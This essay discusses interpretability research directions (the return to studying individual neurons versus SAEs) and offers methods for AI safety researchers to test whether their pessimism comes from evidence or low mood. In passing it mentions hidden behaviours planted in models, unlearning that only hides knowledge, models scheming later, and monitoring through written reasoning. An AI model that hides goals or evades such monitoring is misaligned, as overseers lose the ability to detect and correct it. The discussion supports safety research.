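Richard Ngo made the best-known objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that a generation of safety researchers had come to think only about modest improvements, and that large parts of the field no longer tried to do the kind of work that could solve alignment. He thought these researchers had given up without feeling that they had. In his view, the older researchers who had despaired, including those at MIRI, at least knew what they had given up on, while the next generation might never find out.

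He also distrusted the habit of choosing projects by how they would lead to a safer world. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would change, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years.

Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with being right about many of these points long before it was, replied that some people do believe modest improvements can reduce the risk substantially. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress happens this way. Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought incremental work could greatly reduce risk. He added that pursuing a revolution in understanding might achieve more or might waste a lot of time. After Shah's reply, Ngo clarified that he was mainly criticising other parts of the field, though he thought pragmatic interpretability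 could go wrong in the same way.

The charge of giving up without noticing fits the DeepMind team poorly. In its announcement, the team asks whether it is giving up and answers, "Maybe?" It says it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but feels good about its actual aim, which is for AGI to go well. Ngo's worry applies better to people who join the field now. If they learn only the pragmatic approach, they will have no abandoned goal to compare it with, and they won't see complete reverse-engineering as either futile or promising because they will never have considered it.

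The argument from Newton and Darwin has the usual survivorship bias, but the team agreed that undirected science may produce the most important insights. Its members disagreed about how much to prioritise such work, and the team wanted some researchers to continue it. The team thought the work attracted more people than its value justified, but admitted it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was really overcrowded.

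Another reader said that curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths had driven most of the progress in AI, so more research with the same motives might make the danger worse. A longtime critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for writing the post because most people "pivot quietly", but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. This critic thought the field should ask why one approach had dominated for so long, and suggested that a culture of "genius worship" was the cause.

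A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued for keeping the ambitious goal of full understanding. They compared it to debugging, in which a programmer finds the cause of a fault by examining what a program does step by step. One critic asked in reply what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model from memory, no one can hold that much detail in their head. If the person can look things up for as long as necessary, they still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. And if the answer only has to be more reliable than what pragmatic methods provide, it isn't clear why the goal counts as ambitious.

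The critic had become less hopeful about this last version because networks partly compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the component's role hard to establish. Even so, the two sides disagreed more about the goal than about whom to fund. The critic liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted the field to keep them, because they seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful if future AI systems are very different from today's.

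### The return to individual neurons

The strongest new evidence for the goal of full understanding came from studying neurons again. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that led it to SAEs. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found connections in an image model that seemed to spread a car detector over unrelated dog neurons, and they published this as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, since no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such case and knows of no other published one.

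He also retrained the image model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been readable, but 99–100% of those in the new version were easy to interpret. A flaw in the old design had caused the problem, and weak tools had made it look worse.

He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a tiny language model 0 out of 14 for readability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

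These percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before the response counts, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata says so and calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks many of the apparently unrelated jobs developed from an earlier one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who looked only at the finished neuron might reasonably think its jobs were unrelated.

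Anthropic published supporting evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which defines a neuron's role by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated roles, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some of the change since 2023 therefore comes from using a better definition, though a sceptic could say that some of it comes from the new definition being easier to satisfy.

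Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people can use such descriptions to make predictions. An AI judge given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and simulated its strong responses from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. That last figure has the same weakness as the SAE scores of 2024, because nobody knows what that 2.9% increase contains. The first two results are closer to the predictions the DeepMind team asks for, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning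 they have several unrelated jobs.

Cammarata co-wrote that follow-up, so it adds less independent support than a new team's work would. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a better check. It showed in January, nine months before Cammarata's essay, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs.

Critics doubted that all this brings full understanding much closer. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Potts was already part of this dispute, since his arguments were among those that had influenced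 the DeepMind team's change of direction.

Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't explain how the parts of a network work together. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, that later layers read from. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts overlap in this stream even though they do not overlap in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that because of such overlap, even with a perfect list of concepts, some connections between them would look strong but do nothing useful, which would mislead anyone reading the network like a program. They studied these connections in a single-layer network. Anthropic published the work in August 2026, while its priorities were already shifting, so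 full understanding was still a goal but no longer the main one.

### Whether the teams stopped too soon

The neuron findings do little to restore confidence in SAEs. If a network's own neurons are readable, researchers did not need a second network to untangle them, and the DeepMind team was right to cut back on SAEs in March 2025, perhaps with more reason than it knew. The findings also bear on the broader pessimistic view of December 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. That view rested partly on the shortcomings of SAEs, which may have reflected the method more than the networks.

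The neuron findings need not reverse the decision, however. The researcher who began at 15% and faces a cut-off of 30% should return to the old goal only if the findings are at least 2.4 times as likely if full understanding is attainable as if it is not. If they are twice as likely, her estimate rises to 26%, which is much more hopeful but still below the cut-off. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with this, since it came ten days after the company published Shone and Dunlap's results. It is only weak evidence, because the team had been changing direction for a year and Shone did the work in a separate fellowship programme.

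The earlier decision to give up on neurons may be a better example of stopping too soon. According to Cammarata, the standard evidence included one set of connections that nobody had matched and an image model whose design was at fault. The poor scores of 2023 were real measurements, but they came from weaker tools, and one set came from a tiny model. Many researchers then built on the conclusion. Others kept studying neurons, and without them the mistake might have lasted longer.

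The new results also depended on better tools. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, which researchers could not have done nearly as well in 2023. But some of the decisive checks needed no new technology. Anyone could have looked for a second example of the car circuit, and researchers could have retrained the image model with a newer design years earlier.

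Neurons now have to prove useful on tasks that matter, by the DeepMind team's own rule. Shone and Dunlap began testing this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is roughly how SAEs had failed, though neurons required no labels or extra training. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had hidden in a model. They also helped show that several methods that supposedly make a model forget dangerous knowledge appear only to hide it, which a test of the model's answers alone could miss.

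## Checks a researcher can make

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic could test some of their doubts by running rival methods on the same task. A researcher who has begun to feel that the work is futile often has much less evidence, but several checks take only a few hours. Some concern the work, and others concern the researcher's state, which helps show how far to trust the feeling.

### Where else the gloom appears

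*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, which Kat Woods posted on LessWrong on 26 December 2025, suggests two ways to tell whether hopelessness is causing a person's depression or the reverse, one of which is to ask whether they feel hopeless about other things too. If most plans look hopeless to them, including plans outside AI safety, Woods takes the hopelessness to be a symptom of the depression. This fits the idea that people treat a mood as information about whatever they are judging. Woods suggests the same check for anger, where someone who is furious with a colleague can ask whether everything else is annoying them too.

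Questions about something that will be over in a month or two, such as a half-marathon or a friend's job application, work better than questions about a pension or a mortgage. A researcher who expects AI to end the world by 2032 has a reason to be gloomy about a pension or a mortgage, so that gloom may follow from the belief about AI.

Gloom confined to work can also mislead. On LessWrong, asher describes burnout as a set of aversive triggers that fire whenever a person turns to a kind of work that has exhausted them. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with Maslach and Leiter's view that burnout is specific to the job. Someone in that state could look forward to the half-marathon, dread opening the code, and wrongly conclude that mood plays no part in their pessimism. They could also ask themselves whether an alignment project they have never worked on looks promising. If it does,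 their doubts are at least not about the whole field.

An enthusiast can use the same check. If they expect every plan they hear about to succeed, their confidence in their own agenda is weak evidence that it will work.

Woods also suggests comparing when one has felt hopeless about AI safety with when one's mental health has been poor. If a person was once depressed but hopeful about AI safety, or pessimistic about it but well, the pessimism and the depression are probably unrelated. For example, if someone has given the field low odds for years and felt fine, a depression that began in March probably has another cause.

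A researcher can compare when their estimate of alignment's odds fell with when their mood did. Even if the estimate fell years earlier, the two may be related, because a person can live with low odds for years and stop coping once the deadline seems close. A depressed person may wrongly remember having always had doubts, so old messages and funding applications are more reliable than memory. It also helps to add the dates of research results to the comparison. If the estimate collapsed during a month without new results, something other than results probably lowered it.

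Neither check can show whether the pessimism is justified when a researcher is demoralized and the project is also failing. Among 100 researchers who all feel that their project is futile, suppose 40 are demoralized but have worthwhile projects, 30 are in good spirits and have futile ones, and 30 are demoralized and have futile ones. Even if asking about other plans identified all 70 demoralized people without error, 30 of them would still be right about their project. Finding that a researcher is demoralized should therefore lower the estimated chance of futility from 60% to 43%, which is no reason to dismiss the feeling. The timeline may not help distinguish those 30 from the other 40, because mood and hope could have fallen together in both groups.

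### Rest as a test

A tired researcher can take a break and see whether their judgment changes. Woods is sceptical of time off as a cure, but a break could still be an informative test.

Research on holidays gives some idea of how long the effect lasts. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023) pooled 13 studies of 1,428 employees, whose holidays averaged 11 days. Well-being improved by a modest 0.25 standard deviations, and after the first week back it no longer differed significantly from its pre-holiday level. *I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) pooled 32 studies and found a large effect that faded more slowly. *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that well-being was still higher 21 days after people returned, and that the researchers think the benefit could last up to 43 days. Because these findings differ, a researcher should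 reassess the work within a week of returning, when some benefit should remain according to both analyses.

The researcher should write down an estimate before going on vacation and then leave the question alone while away. In Grant and colleagues' analysis, people who detached mentally from work were among those who gained most. Grant says in University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting* that people who think about work on holiday "might as well be at the office". A researcher who spends the vacation wondering whether alignment is possible has not run the test. Exercise also seems to help more than lying still, according to Reynolds.

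None of these studies measured what people thought of their work, so the size of any effect on judgment is a guess. In the earlier example, the estimated probability that an exhausted researcher's work was futile came to 44%. Suppose that, after a real recovery, the feeling of futility persists in 80% of people with futile projects and 30% of people with worthwhile ones. The estimate should then rise to 68% if the feeling persists and fall to 19% if it fades. But if the researcher comes back still exhausted, the feeling might persist in 95% and 85% of cases, and its persistence would raise the estimate only to 47%. So the researcher needs to check for recovery by some other sign, such as sleep, before drawing a conclusion from the feeling.

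Two weeks off may also be the wrong treatment. Torges (2026), in *You're not burning out because you're tired*, writes that one person can work 70-hour weeks without burning out because the work sustains them, while another slowly burns out on 35. He thinks low energy alone usually doesn't cause serious burnout, because most people who feel bad in a job try to fix the problem and leave if they can't. If he is right, a researcher can come back rested to a job that still doesn't suit them and mistake their dislike of it for a judgment about the agenda. Spending ten days on a small side project they enjoy would be a better test of whether the job is the problem than taking ten days off.

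When the feeling fades after a break, rest may not be the reason. People tend to take breaks when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few weeks later anyway. A holiday also removes daily reminders of failed experiments without changing the results. The researcher may also return to a different task. Rodriguez reports that some people in Greenberg's survey became less anxious once they began concrete work, so starting a new project could make a researcher feel better about an old one that is still unsound.

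### When to get help first

Some symptoms need treatment whatever the checks show. Anyone who for two weeks has felt low most of the day, nearly every day, or has lost interest in things they used to enjoy, should see a doctor or psychologist. Trouble sleeping, eating or getting through ordinary tasks makes this more urgent. Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact a crisis line or emergency services immediately, before doing any of these checks.

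Woods writes that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to help if hopelessness is the underlying problem. Woods formed this impression from acquaintances, and it should not put anyone off treatment, especially since Woods also says that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression. A clinician can treat depression without having an opinion on alignment. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice for people in the field last updated in April 2023, also says that it is no substitute for professional help.

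### Naming the evidence

To check a pessimistic judgment, a researcher can write down, in a sentence or two, what they observed that changed their mind and when. They can then ask how likely that observation would have been if the work were sound. A colleague can examine a specific claim such as "The detector failed on the larger model in September", but not "It has become clear that none of this works".

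Writing the reasons down may also show that they support a different conclusion. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an independent researcher explains why they stopped after four years. They had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and then two funds rejected their applications. Their results had not been good enough to persuade the original funder to continue, and they had not built relationships with people who could vouch for them. These reasons concern one person's career, and the researcher tells others to stay in the field.

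Asking a researcher to name an observation that supports their pessimism can be unfair when a well-founded belief formed gradually. They may cite three years without results, provided they also say how soon a sound project should have produced some. A gloomy researcher can also find a supporting observation too easily, because every project has setbacks. Asking for the best observation against pessimism as well makes it harder to pass by citing only setbacks.

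A researcher can check their pessimism with someone who holds the opposite view. The researcher should show this person the results before giving any conclusion, and ask what they would have expected to see by now. A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, so a friend who reads the same forum and regularly eats with the researcher is a poor choice.

Annie Duke, author of *Quit*, recommends another kind of outsider. Coaching for Leaders summarizes this as someone who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings, and who has your permission to be frank. A sibling or an old colleague may notice that the researcher has been miserable since moving cities. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* announces a project to ask families, partners and former colleagues how the field looks from outside its norms. Such people usually can't assess an interpretability method, and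 an expert who disagrees about the method may not know how the researcher has been sleeping, so it is worth asking one of each.

### Predictions with dates

People remember their past expectations badly. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported on students who had estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to overstate the odds they had given to events they thought had happened. A researcher whose experiment has just failed may similarly feel that they knew it would.

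Researchers can check whether they are too pessimistic about their own experiments by writing down predictions, each with a probability, a date and a result that anybody could check. For instance, a researcher might give a 30% chance that by 30 June their method will identify the hidden goal in at least seven of ten test models. If events they rate at 30% keep happening half the time, they are too pessimistic.

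A researcher needs many predictions to detect a bias in them. Out of 20 independent predictions at 30%, about six should come true, and ten or more would come true by luck only about 5% of the time. If the real chance were 50%, ten or more would come true about 59% of the time, so even a bias this large would often go unnoticed. Few researchers complete 20 separate experiments in a year, but a researcher can also predict whether a colleague will finish some code by a given date or whether a reviewer will accept a paper.

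Someone who scores well on such predictions is good at forecasting the next month, but may still misjudge a ten-year agenda. Progress on a proxy task can match the forecast without bringing the real goal any closer. Predictions can also fulfil themselves, because a person who expects an experiment to fail may put less care into it.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ties a decision to a prediction. Duke calls such rules "kill criteria" and says that the best ones contain a state and a date, such as "unless the method works on a second model by 1 March, I will stop". Researchers choose them in advance so that the emotions of the moment can't interfere. In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, she explains why a goal needs an "unless" with the example of a runner who broke her leg at mile eight of the 2019 London Marathon. The runner went on to the end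 because anything short of the finish line would have counted as failure.

According to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?*, Duke also advises redoing the cost-benefit analysis at set intervals. This would help a demoralized researcher, who otherwise redoes it whenever they feel discouraged. The people described in a Wharton Executive Education guide (2023) went further and planned in advance how to overcome obstacles that should not end the project.

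People are much better at making such rules than at keeping them. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that required them to set two limits with every purchase, the loss and the gain at which they would sell. Most planned to sell after a small loss and wait for a larger gain. But once they were losing, they moved the loss limit further away, and when they were winning, they sold before reaching the gain limit.

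The team then ran experiments in which 2,621 participants could accept a series of fair bets and stop at any time. More than 80% planned to stop sooner when losing than when winning, and on average they set the gain limit at over three times the loss limit. But in practice, people without a binding plan were more likely to stop after a win than after a loss. Some participants set limits they could later ignore, and most did ignore them, yet this group was as willing to start betting as participants whose limits were binding. A rule that nobody enforces may therefore encourage a researcher to begin a risky agenda without helping them leave it.

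Bets on a screen are simpler than research. Each bet was fair regardless of earlier results, so participants learned nothing from losing. But a researcher can learn something in March that makes a rule set in January foolish, such as that new tools have sped up the work.

*You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, describes a possible compromise. In a study by Henderson and colleagues, some people planned to drop a failing strategy as soon as they met a particular difficulty, while others planned to stop at that point and think about whether the strategy still suited them. Those who planned to think remained sensitive to how well they were progressing. But a researcher who stops to think can also move the limit, as the traders did. To prevent that, somebody else can make the decision, or a funder can release money for the next stage only if the result has arrived.

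The writer's mood also affects the rule. An enthusiast will set a distant date, and a demoralized researcher may set one too early for even a sound project to meet. It is best to write the rule at the start of a project and include an estimate of how quickly a sound project would produce results.

Duke also offers a rule of thumb that suits demoralized people badly: anyone who is thinking about quitting should probably have quit already. Low mood can make a person think about quitting every day, whether the project is good or bad. She bases the rule on Levitt's coin-toss study, which measured people's happiness, not the value of the work they left.

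### Chan's audit of a plan

Lawrence Chan tried a similar exercise for the AI safety community as a whole in *Have we already lost*, a three-part post from April 2026. The title's question felt pressing to Chan, who took that feeling as a reason to look at the evidence, not as an answer. Having "lost" would mean that disaster was now both likely and effectively outside the community's control.

Chan begins with the three-step plan as it stood in mid-2024. First, the community would gain time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause if their models became dangerous. Second, it would develop AI systems that could double or triple research productivity, and methods good enough to keep those systems under control. Third, it would turn the AI systems' work into technical and policy solutions, the step people had thought about least. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development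 soon and that people could not solve alignment in time without AI's help.

Chan lists several things that went wrong. Most companies made weaker promises in their policies than Anthropic did, and Anthropic then loosened its own policy. AI progress was fast enough that Chan could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The ambitious research agendas had not succeeded, the community had come to depend heavily on Anthropic, and the US government openly opposed "AI safety".

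Some of Chan's reasons for optimism had held since 2024, such as the American public's distrust of AI. Two new ones were that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, and that improvised, empirical alignment methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still poor at covert action, and their written reasoning still helped people monitor them. Chan concludes that the community has not lost.

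The audit is useful because it treats good news the same way as bad, and because each item can be checked separately, so readers can say where they disagree. One reader replied that the plan had belonged to one part of the community, not the whole field. Another objected to the definition of losing, since people outside the community might still be able to steer events.

In the sharpest reply, a commenter asked whether the models' good behaviour was a reason for optimism at all, since a well-known pessimistic forecast also predicted that models would behave well at this stage and scheme only later. If an optimist and a pessimist both expected the same behaviour, observing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence for either view over the other. Chan's claim is stronger against pessimists who expected the methods to fail sooner.

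But Chan wrote down the 2024 plan in 2026, after learning how it had gone. Hindsight could make the failed assumptions easier to remember and make the plan look more naive than it was. The post also gives no probabilities from 2024, so readers can't tell how large a difference "better than expected" describes. The most reliable parts draw on records from the time, such as the blog post that proposed the companies' policies and METR's graph of how long a task AI systems can complete, first published in March 2025. A researcher auditing their own agenda should therefore start from the original funding proposal.

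Audits also go out of date. Newer models' written reasoning had become harder to follow by the end of 2026, so Chan's entry on monitoring already needed rechecking.

### A researcher after three years

Hanna, a hypothetical researcher, has spent three years without a breakthrough on a method for detecting hidden goals in language models from their internal activity. In April she tells her partner that the work is pointless, and puts the chance that the agenda is sound at 2%.

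In her funding proposal, she gave the agenda a 30% chance of being sound and thought a sound agenda was equally likely to produce breakthroughs at a rate of 0.2 or 1 a year. Three years without a breakthrough should lower her estimate to 11%. If a breakthrough is worth 50 years of the alternative, she should now stop if her estimate is below 7.5%. At 11% she should carry on for up to another 14 months, and at 2% she should leave today.

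She starts with her own state and notices that a friend's job application looks doomed to her as well. In her notebook, she put the agenda's chance of success at 20% after one year and 15% after two, in line with the evidence, but her estimate fell to 2% in February. She ran no experiments that month, but her father fell ill and she stopped sleeping. She has now felt low nearly every day for three weeks, so she sees her doctor before doing anything else. In May, when she is sleeping again, she takes two weeks off and doesn't think about the agenda. Four days after returning, she puts the chance at 6%.

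She is less pessimistic after resting, but her estimate of 6% is still below the cut-off. When she tries to name what she has observed, she remembers a test from the previous September. Her detector had worked on a small model but did little better than guessing on a larger one. She had never included this result in the 11%. She judges that such a failure is twice as likely if the agenda is unsound as if it is sound, which lowers the 11% to 6%. The match with her rested estimate may be a coincidence, but she now has a reason that other people can examine.

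Hanna's low mood is a reason to distrust her pessimism, and the September test is a reason to stop. These checks are compatible because they explain different parts of the fall in her estimate. The test accounts for the drop from 11% to 6%, and her mood probably accounts for the drop from 6% to 2%. She should not average the checks or count them as votes. She should use what she learned about her mood to decide how much weight to give a feeling, and base the estimate itself on evidence about the work.

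She then shows the raw results to Imre, a former colleague who thinks the agenda is 60% likely to be sound. He finds that somebody mislabelled part of the September data, so the test result is unusable and Hanna returns to her estimate of 11%. They have a real disagreement about the evidence, and they can settle much of it by repeating the test in a month. They agree that the detector would reach 70% accuracy on the larger model in about 75% of cases if the agenda is sound and 20% if it is not. Before running the test, they write down the chance of reaching 70% that follows from their estimates of the agenda, which is 26% for Hanna and 53% for Imre. Hanna's manager agrees to move her to another project if the detector hasn't reached 70% by 30 June, with no extension.

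If the detector reaches 70%, Hanna's belief will rise to about 32% and she should continue. It reaches 57%, so her belief falls to 4% and she moves to the other project, which is also in alignment. In April she had thought of leaving the field. One detector's failure is very little evidence about the field, so she puts off that decision until she has been well for some months. She was right to stop, but she had also been ill, so she keeps seeing her doctor.

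If the September test had never happened and Hanna had still felt at 6% after resting, her choice would have been harder. She might have noticed something she couldn't yet put into words, or she might not have fully recovered. With a cut-off so close and no urgent deadline, she could have kept the original 14-month limit, booked a review after three months, and asked Imre to look for whatever she had noticed.

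The same result lowers Imre's belief from 60% to about 32%, so he could reasonably take over the project that Hanna has left. But his optimism needs checking too. If he was still at 60% after the same three silent years, with the same assumptions about speed, he must have started at about 83%. He should be able to say what he knew at the start that justified that figure.
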